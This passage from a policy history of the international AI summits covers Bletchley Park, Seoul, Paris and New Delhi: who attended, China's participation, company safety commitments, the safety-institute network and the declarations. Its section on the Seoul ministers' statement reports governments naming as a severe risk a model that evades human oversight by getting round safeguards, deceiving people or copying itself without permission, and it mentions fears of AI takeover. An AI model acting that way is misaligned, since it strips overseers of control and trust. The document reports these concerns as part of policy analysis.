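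Outside government, the balance shifted towards business. Academia and civil society had slightly more places than industry at Bletchley Park, but at Seoul they had nine and industry had 18. Four of the industry places went to South Korean companies (LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom). There were again no trade unions. The Ada Lovelace Institute returned, but the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now, two of the main groups raising present-day harms in 2023, did not. Chinese organisations were again present, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent.

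South Korea offered more places at a separate event, the AI Global Forum, which its foreign ministry held at the same site on the second day. CSIS wrote that most of the participants were the same as at the summit, so the forum probably did little to broaden participation.

### The risks that ministers named

The ministers' statement is much more specific about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers agreed that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it could meaningfully help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have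 proposals ready for the next summit in France.

At Bletchley Park, governments had replaced a passage about AI systems seeking influence with a vaguer one about "unintended issues of control". Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries, not including China, accepted language close to the original. This is weak evidence that China had been the obstacle. China had called publicly for human control of AI, and in June 2024 CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research academy, described AI as a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears of an AI takeover, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Other things had also changed since November. Ministers in Seoul could draw on an interim report on advanced AI that an international panel of scientists had published just before the summit.

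India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and other developing countries signed the statement, so a fairly broad group of governments could agree on detailed language about weapons and loss of control. The leaders' declaration came from a much smaller and more like-minded group and does not mention either.

The wider agenda had less effect on how governments described present-day harms. The programme for the ministers' second session included damage to the environment, effects on jobs, misinformation and "unethical bias". None of the three Seoul texts mentions misinformation or bias, and they discuss jobs mainly in terms of retraining workers. The environment received more attention. The ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource consumption, which the Bletchley Declaration does not mention, and suggested using low-power chips.

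South Korea is a major chip maker, and its science minister said at the close that it would share its successes with low-power chips. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also traced this part of the statement to South Korea's plans for energy-efficient semiconductors. All but two of the 27 signatories had joined the Bletchley Declaration, so a co-host with different interests explains the new subject much better than a change of guests does. The statement does not address the complaints about data centres that Lehuedé had described in Chile, at least not in the same form, since it does not mention water or the people who live near them.

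### A Chinese company signs

On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

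Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the framework would state the level at which a severe risk was "deemed intolerable" and how the company would stay below it. If precautions could not keep the risk low enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the summit in France.

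Zhipu had accepted a commitment on severe risks the day before its government declined to join one. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the commitments were voluntary and each company would write its own thresholds, taking advice from "home governments as appropriate", which for Zhipu meant Beijing. The company did not agree to let foreign officials test its models, and its signature did not bind the Chinese government.

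Signing appealed to Zhipu because it wanted customers and partners abroad. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said it was "imperative" to develop robust safety measures as AI advanced. The British government also benefited, because it could say that companies from the world's two biggest AI powers had made the same promises, although Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Zhipu was not on the summit's list of participants. Tencent was on the list but did not sign in May, and Alibaba, which had been on the Bletchley list, was neither a listed participant in Seoul nor a signatory.

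Several Chinese experts welcomed the agreement. Yi Zeng wanted companies and countries to share what they learned from assessing risks, so that others would not repeat the same mistakes. He also said that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that each company's precautions would protect others as well as itself. That would be hard while each company set its own thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the scientific report, said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary commitments.

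*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) identified only three companies that had published frameworks by November 2024: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More organisations had signed the commitments by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### How the network chose its members

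The leaders attached the short Seoul Statement of Intent to their declaration. It set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for research on AI safety. Members might share information about models, monitor accidents and develop tests together. In September 2024 the US government named ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This list differed from the statement's 11 signatories. Germany and Italy had signed, but only the EU would represent them in the network. Kenya received a place although it had not signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

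Those choices make China's absence harder to explain. China had not signed the Statement of Intent, but neither had Kenya. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that Kenya and Australia, like China, had no official AI safety institute when the network first met. Adan and colleagues found no formal rules on who could join, and thought the network was still closer to a gathering than an organisation. The founding members could have invited China without breaking any rule, just as a summit host could have.

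China's government was not invited to the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. In September, Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had left open a slight possibility of Chinese participation. She told the Associated Press that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", as reported in ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. She also thought every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism. Individual Chinese experts did join some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

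The political mood was less open. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued in a recorded message to the meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". The same week, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that could surpass people at every task.

China may have had its own reasons for staying out. Elmgren and Guest suggested that Chinese institutions were competing to become the official institute, with Beijing and Shanghai each setting up a local body that year. China might also have disliked following a model created by Britain and the United States, and founding an institute to join the network, only to be refused, would have been embarrassing. Despite that risk, two prominent scientists at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, publicly urged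 China in July 2024 to create an institute and take part. That November, Li and Li (2024) argued in the China Daily article *Can't leave China out of AI* that the world could not set norms for AI without Beijing. Three months later, DigiChina still considered the full story unclear.

Adan and two colleagues proposed a compromise in which countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, while others could be associates or observers with access to some of the work. Chinese universities, research groups or individual scientists could join at the lower levels. This would suit some of the network's subjects much better than others. Institutes lose little by sharing a definition of an AI accident or software for running tests. But a method for getting dangerous biological advice out of a model is sensitive even between allies, and the authors thought institutes might share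 such methods only where their governments already exchanged intelligence.

### The network since 2024

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. This gave China a body that could apply to join the network, and DigiChina interpreted the launch as a bid for a seat. Any such bid had not succeeded by July 2026, when the network still had its ten original members, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute. The paper mentions neither a Chinese application nor an invitation to China.

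At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The network still had the same members, but its framing of risk had shifted, at least on paper.

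The network's current work is technical. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance for independent organisations that test AI models. It covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's full abilities so that testers do not underestimate it. In a related article, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone make weapons or mount a cyber attack.

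The American institute does not treat the network's work on measurement as politically neutral. Before the New Delhi summit, NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which the institute belongs, said it would use discussions in the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for high scientific standards. The network's focus on measurement rather than national security may therefore not make it easier for China to join.

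## February 2025: Paris widens the guest list, and the United States and Britain decline to sign

France hosted the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Keir Starmer's Labour Party had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the summit. French President Emmanuel Macron called the meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. China signed the joint statement, but Britain did not, although it had first brought China into the series.

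### Whom France invited

Macron's office expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society, "invited on an inclusive basis", according to a background note republished by IEU Monitoring (2025). The office said it had chosen guests who were committed to "the action promoted by the Summit" and wanted to contribute to the debate. Almost anyone interested in AI could meet that standard, whereas Clifford had wanted only companies "building the most powerful models" at Bletchley Park.

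France also had a commercial reason to invite so many participants. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted that the size of the meeting made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment in its AI industry. The government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

India co-chaired the summit. Macron's office presented this as proof that France was not acting alone, and compared AI with vaccine sharing during the pandemic, which it also thought required an inclusive approach. The role gave India influence over the preparations. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French one, chaired a working group on governance of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group met for seven months, according to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

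A steering committee of some 40 countries and international institutions, with members from universities, business and civil society, met five times. It guided five groups preparing the summit's results. *AI Action Summit* (2025), from the French Foreign Ministry, lists their themes as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 700 people had joined these groups since the summer of 2024. France also held five meetings for civil society, which over 500 organisations attended.

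The public also contributed through an online consultation that closed on 4 November 2024. It drew 11,661 participants, who submitted 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, according to the results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* The Future Society, a non-profit, ran a separate consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, unions and other organisations, according to its report *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

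These consultations took place months before the summit, whereas Britain had held its official events in the last three weeks before its own. The organisers' summary, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, reported that citizens and experts agreed on the need for stronger regulation, but governments promised none in the final statement. Most of the guests also arrived too late to change the wording. EU officials had sent member states the text "to be adopted" on 7 February, three days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

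### A vice premier in the group photograph

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, as Xi Jinping's special representative. *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, published in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called this a significant rise in rank since Bletchley Park, where a vice-minister of science led the delegation without the title of special representative.

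Zhang's attendance followed from an agreement between Xi and Macron. In a joint statement issued during Xi's visit to France in May 2024, China said it was willing to attend. In Paris, Macron met Zhang and thanked Xi for sending him, and Zhang posed with heads of state and government for the official photograph, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Wu Zhaohui was not in the equivalent photograph in 2023.

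Zhang oversaw industry, information technology and workplace safety and, in Geopolitechs's view, saw AI mainly as a way to modernise manufacturing. His speech fitted that description. According to Xinhua's summary, he spoke about cooperating on innovation, sharing the benefits of AI and improving global governance, and invited developers to a conference in Shanghai. China's foreign ministry had said before the summit that it hoped to advance the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement in which countries promised a dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

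### What the statement covered

The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other counts are slightly higher. Climate Action, an organiser of environmental events, counted 61 countries, so a few governments may have signed later.

By the UN's regional groupings, 32 of the 58 countries that signed were European, 12 Asian, seven African and four Latin American, and the other three were Australia, Canada and New Zealand. By the income rule used earlier for Bletchley Park and Seoul, 16 were developing countries, compared with eight at Seoul. Their share of the signatories barely changed, because all 27 EU members signed individually. The African Union Commission signed for the first time, but only seven of the African Union's 55 member states signed individually.

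Governments promised to narrow the "digital divide" between countries with and without access to AI, and called for open, ethical and safe AI. The table shows how they dealt with the main concerns raised at the earlier summits.

| Concern | Paris statement |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Absent |
| Loss of human control | Absent |
| Disinformation | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
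| Unequal access | First of six priorities, with a new platform for public interest AI |
| Jobs | A network of observatories to study effects on work |
| Energy and environment | A priority, with an observatory run with the International Energy Agency |
| Market concentration | Something to avoid, as part of the priority on innovation |
| Bias and discrimination | Neither word appears; human rights and gender equality are among the subjects for "global reflection" |

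The statement's only paragraph on "Trust and Safety" has three sentences. In it, governments praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Seoul ministers had hoped to bring proposals to France on the level at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks, but the statement contains none. It also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had agreed to at Bletchley Park, although Yoshua Bengio's team had published the first full edition less than two weeks earlier.

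The signatories claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", although ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider how much energy their models used. The observatories, however, went further than anything agreed in Seoul.

The text suited China in several ways. It favoured open AI models, which Wu had asked for in 2023, and repeated the UN commitments on a dialogue and a scientific panel. It also listed China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next "milestones" for AI. France may have added that reference without being asked, but summit texts rarely contain such a visible trace of one guest. Unlike the ministers' statement in Seoul, the Paris statement did not call for outside testing of frontier models.

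Of the 27 countries that had signed the Seoul text on weapons and loss of control nine months earlier, 21 signed the Paris statement, which left out these severe risks. The exceptions were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The larger and different group of signatories therefore does not explain the omission. France had chosen its five themes long before the delegations arrived.

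### Vance's speech and the American refusal

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke on the second day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and told the other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company's market position.

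Vance then criticised authoritarian governments, without naming China. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and that some regimes had stolen the technology to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and try to stop adversaries from acquiring similar abilities. He warned other countries that partnership with such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" and "never pays off", citing cheap, subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment.

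Vance raised state surveillance, which no summit declaration had mentioned, in front of a Chinese vice premier. Some of the audience would have recognised his example of 5G equipment from experiences such as Britain's with Huawei. He warned against buying from China but did not call for its removal from the summits. He left after his speech and missed the addresses by the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, and by Macron.

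The US government did not publish its reasons for refusing to sign, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted. Press reports described objections to the wording. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders declaration at AI summit* mentioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", and CSIS wrote that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the speech and the new administration's other policies.

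### Britain's reasons

A British spokesperson said the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but declined to sign because the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Asked about American influence, Downing Street said "this isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

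The government kept to this explanation. In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal, and the minister Twycross (2025) answered by letter in almost the same words.

Britain's security objection is plausible because the statement does not mention weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. However, the government never published the wording it would have preferred. A note above the text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so Britain had already accepted that limit twice. The complaint about global governance is weaker still, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted as a landmark, was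 no clearer about which institutions should govern AI.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

### Why China signed and Britain did not

The change of administration in Washington is the best-supported explanation for the American refusal to sign. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration and both main texts in Seoul. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vance contrasted the subject of his speech with that of the 2023 summit. The change of administration does not explain Britain's refusal, and it has little to do with China's signature, since China had agreed to take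 part eight months before Trump took office.

France's choice of agenda does much more to explain why China signed. Beijing's priorities since 2023 had been access to technology, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. France put all of these in the statement and left out the testing commitments that China had not accepted in Seoul. The same choice created the gap that Britain complained about. But it does not explain the American refusal. CSIS observed that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's shift from risks to opportunity, investment and lighter regulation, and the reported American objections were to other parts of the text.

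The evidence that Britain followed the United States is circumstantial. Alliance News cited reports that Britain would refuse after Washington had raised concerns. The BBC noted that the British government was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium. It would also have been awkward for Britain to be the only prominent country to refuse a statement it mostly agreed with, so the American decision probably made Britain's easier. But no public evidence shows that Washington asked Britain to refuse, and British officials may have had real doubts about a text so weak on security.

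Competition with China had sharpened in January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best and shook financial markets. DW, the German broadcaster, linked Vance's warning about cheap technology to companies like DeepSeek, though Vance did not mention it in his speech. Neither the United States nor Britain objected publicly to signing alongside China. DeepSeek's success may help to explain the tone in Paris, including von der Leyen's insistence that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs", but little connects it to the two governments' decisions not to sign the statement.

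Some Chinese participants were surprised to see Washington and Europe quarrel in public, because they had assumed the two agreed about AI safety. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* records speculation that China and the EU might now work more closely together, but most of those present doubted it. Analysts quoted by the state-run China Daily (2025) were more confident, and thought the American refusal to sign made Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

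### China's AI safety association

On 11 February, at an official side event, Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. It has eight members, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-linked academy CAICT. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed the 2023 paper on extreme AI risks.

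The association is much less substantial than its British counterpart. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found no separate staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. The association did not test models itself, although several members did, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name puts development first. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, wrote that the association had government support, but Singer and his co-authors could not find out which department provided it.

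They concluded that its main purpose was to represent China abroad. The network structure also spared Beijing from choosing between institutions that had competed for the role. Geopolitechs was more sceptical. It described a loose network with no secretariat and suggested that the government had not yet decided what it wanted. In 2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* still found that China lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

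The document the association circulated in Paris was nevertheless far more direct about danger than the governments' statement. It proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", cooperation against terrorists' use of AI, and ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. It also called for safety institutes to exchange information, with the UN as the central forum. Experts close to China's government were thus promoting language on catastrophe at a side event that was absent from the statement the government signed. They may have been trying to persuade Beijing as well as foreigners.

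Fu Ying also debated open models with Bengio. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she argued that openness helps people find and fix safety problems, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals and others could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to spot.

Cooperating with the association was especially difficult for Americans, because the US government had put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. Singapore had already worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the company pledges from Seoul, as Zhipu had done, but the organisers simply added their names to a website two days before the summit.

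### Two kinds of disappointment

Researchers who worried about advanced AI thought the summit had abandoned its original purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which had been a guest at Bletchley Park, urged countries not to sign the statement, saying it was too vague and unambitious. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but CSIS found that they preferred to show new products at the summit, and none presented its framework there. Participants discussed loss of control mainly at side events, where Bengio often spoke.

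Groups concerned with rights, work and public information had less reason to reject the statement, since its priorities included the future of work, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The Center for Democracy & Technology and BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, endorsed it. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the British government risked its "hard-won credibility" on trustworthy AI by not signing.

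They doubted whether governments and companies would act on it. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned in Paris that productivity gains from AI could increase inequality. People who attended told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that promises of open, sustainable AI in the public interest were in tension with the industry's direction. CSIS noticed a similar change in Macron's speech. He described a European approach that protected intellectual property, creativity and children, but he did not emphasise fundamental rights, which had been central to EU policy on AI since 2020.

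## February 2026: New Delhi and the first summit hosted by a developing country

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country and the first open to the public. China endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

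### India's aims

S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, had explained the economic aim in a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Krishnan said AI was probably the last chance for countries in the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". According to ISAS, a Singapore institute that studies South Asia, India wanted international cooperation on AI to produce social and economic results, and it did not want developing countries to be passive recipients of other people's rules.

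The government organised the summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras". The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists them as skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, efficiency and resilience, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. Only the theme of safe and trusted AI was mainly about the dangers of AI.

A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, whose director had spoken at Bletchley Park, questioned whether India could speak for the Global South. It argued that the term covers governments that compete for the same investment, and that India sells software platforms to poorer countries. India also depended on American companies for much of its computing infrastructure. According to the Press Information Bureau, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had committed 5.65 trillion rupees (more than $60 billion)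 to data centres and related projects in India. AI Now expected the government's talk of "democratising" AI to mean wider access to these companies' products without any reduction in the companies' power.

### Which governments came

India invited more than a hundred countries, according to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026) by Akashvani News, the country's public radio service. Krishnan said the invitations focused particularly on the Global South. More than 20 heads of state or government and about 60 ministers attended.

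The leaders represented the Global South less well than the invitation list did. Before the summit, StratNews Global, an Indian news site, named 13 countries whose presidents or prime ministers planned to attend. Eight were European, including France, Spain and the Netherlands. The others were Brazil, Bhutan, Kazakhstan, Sri Lanka and Mauritius, the only African country among them.

The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, who was much less senior than Vance. The heads of the leading American AI companies also attended. Perrigo (2026) reported in the TIME article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, posed for photographs with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

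It is harder to establish whom India left out. Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, did not endorse the declaration, but no public evidence shows whether India invited either. South Africa, Türkiye and Nigeria are also missing from the list of endorsers, although Nigeria had signed at all three earlier summits. According to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an article from an Indian government agency, delegations from more than 100 countries took part. Only 90 countries endorsed the declaration, so some governments must have attended and declined to endorse it.

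### China's delegation

Krishnan confirmed in late December 2025 that India had formally invited China, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. India and China are strategic rivals, but their relations were improving. Modi had visited China in August for a regional summit, and direct flights had resumed. Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* cited an Indian newspaper's view that the invitation was another step towards better relations. The invitation does not seem to have led to an argument like the British one of 2023, and India does not appear to have reserved part of the programme for like-minded countries.

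The first public word that China would attend came on 4 February, less than two weeks before the summit opened. The source was a consultant who advises on Chinese technology policy, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties*. India's consul general in Shanghai later called Beijing's participation a sign of "growing positive momentum", NDTV reported.

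Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation. Chen held the same rank as Wu Zhaohui had at Bletchley Park, well below that of the vice premier who went to Paris. According to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University, Chen spoke at the plenary session on 19 February, presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI development in the Global South. Chen also called for countries to carry out a UN resolution on helping one another build AI capacity. Perrigo wrote that China was "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. That may fairly describe China's visibility, but it understates its official role.

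### Entry to the venue

People could be included in the summit by entering the venue, joining a working group that prepared it, or influencing the declaration. Of the three, India did most to widen access to the venue.

NeGD put attendance at about 600,000 people in person, with more than 900,000 views online. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), Alanoca and Okolo compare the first figure with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park, but the New Delhi total measures something different because it covers six days and includes visitors to a large technology exhibition, many of them students. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the close that more than 500,000 people had visited the exhibition, according to Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety,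 and scale* (2026) gave 300,000. A second official report called the figure of 500,000 "footfall", which often means entries, so someone who came on three days may have been counted three times.

That report, Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit & Expo provides common platform for policymakers* (2026), also gives figures closer to the guest lists of earlier summits. It lists more than 500 "AI leaders", over 100 founders and chief executives, nearly 400 chief technical officers, and 150 academics and researchers. Even if none of these groups overlap, they total about 1,150 people, roughly as many as France had expected from business and civil society.

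Krishnan described the open admission as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI, Brookings reported. The organisers received more registrations than they had estimated, and they added a day and lengthened the exhibition's hours, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21*.

Hickok and colleagues wrote that the organisers did not permit civil society to attend on 19 February, when Modi, the visiting leaders and the company chiefs spoke. The organisers made the decision at short notice, apparently for security reasons. They also kept out the general public, so the closure was not aimed specifically at campaigners, but the company chiefs could still attend. The hall was more than half empty when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis spoke, which makes it difficult to blame a lack of space.

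Alanoca and Okolo called this the physical exclusion of civil society. They also cited Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who praised the summit for not being invitation-only but pointed out that its dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

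### Places in the working groups

Each of the seven themes had a working group, and the Indian government said that more than 100 countries had engaged with them. This was a much broader process than the one before Paris, in which 29 states joined the working group on governance. But "engaged" can mean anything from writing a draft to attending one call, and the government's account did not describe what each country did.

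The best-documented case is that of Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, who served as China's expert in the group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. I-AIIG, where Liang is vice-dean, reported that he took part in several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and on "the Summit's final documents". A place in a working group could therefore give a government a chance to comment on the texts before its minister arrived. No public record shows which recommendations India accepted.

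The groups produced charters, guides and online platforms, including the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and advice for making AI systems reliable. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's argument that India had broadened the debate, but that many of its priorities ended up in such voluntary initiatives, without strong political commitments behind them.

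India also set up expert engagement groups and accredited events before the summit. Hickok and colleagues, from the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre, held one of these events, with more than 400 participants from universities, civil society, companies and governments. They still found little connection between such discussions and governments' decisions. They described a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but leave them out of setting the agenda. They wrote that the terms of inclusion in New Delhi "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They campaign for wider participation and so have an interest in this conclusion, but they had also benefited from India's openness and gave it credit.

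### What the declaration covers

The declaration has a section on each of the seven themes. In it, governments supported cheaper access to AI resources, wider use of AI in public services and the economy, training for workers and officials, scientific cooperation, and more energy-efficient systems. They also recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It does not mention weapons, loss of human control, disinformation, discrimination or human rights. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", but the text contains no promise to test models. It encourages retraining but does not mention job losses.

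Governments created no obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages, and governments only "take note" of or "recognize" most of the new initiatives. Hickok and colleagues regretted that there was no way to track whether anyone kept even the voluntary commitments.

AI companies made a separate set of voluntary promises in New Delhi, which emphasised sharing data on how people use AI and improving systems in under-represented languages. In Seoul, companies had pledged to define intolerable levels of risk. According to Perrigo, the New Delhi "frontier AI commitments" did not overtly mention the earlier attempts to coordinate action on risk.

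The omissions occurred even though some guests worried about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. Altman said the world might be only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence and raised the possibility of a global totalitarian regime. Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, could arrive within five years.

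### Who endorsed it

India released the declaration late on 21 February with the endorsement of 88 countries and international organisations, according to Fortune (2026). A slightly later list from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), has 89. The Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the release.

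The table compares the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration with those that signed in Paris. It uses the same UN regions and the same rule for developing countries as before.

| Group | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 58 | 90 |
| Africa | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 13 |
| Developing countries | 16 | 37 |
| Developing countries' share | 28% | 41% |

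By this measure, India brought in more of the Global South. But the New Delhi list still has only 12 of Africa's 54 UN members, and it omits the African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris. The list covers a wide range of political systems and includes Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and Cuba and the United States.

Of the 27 countries that had signed the detailed Seoul text on weapons and loss of control, 25 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentioned none of those dangers. Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse it.

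### Why the United States, Britain and China all agreed

The American position had barely changed since Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". Common Dreams, an American news site, concluded on 20 February that the United States would apparently not sign the declaration, but the United States endorsed it a day later.

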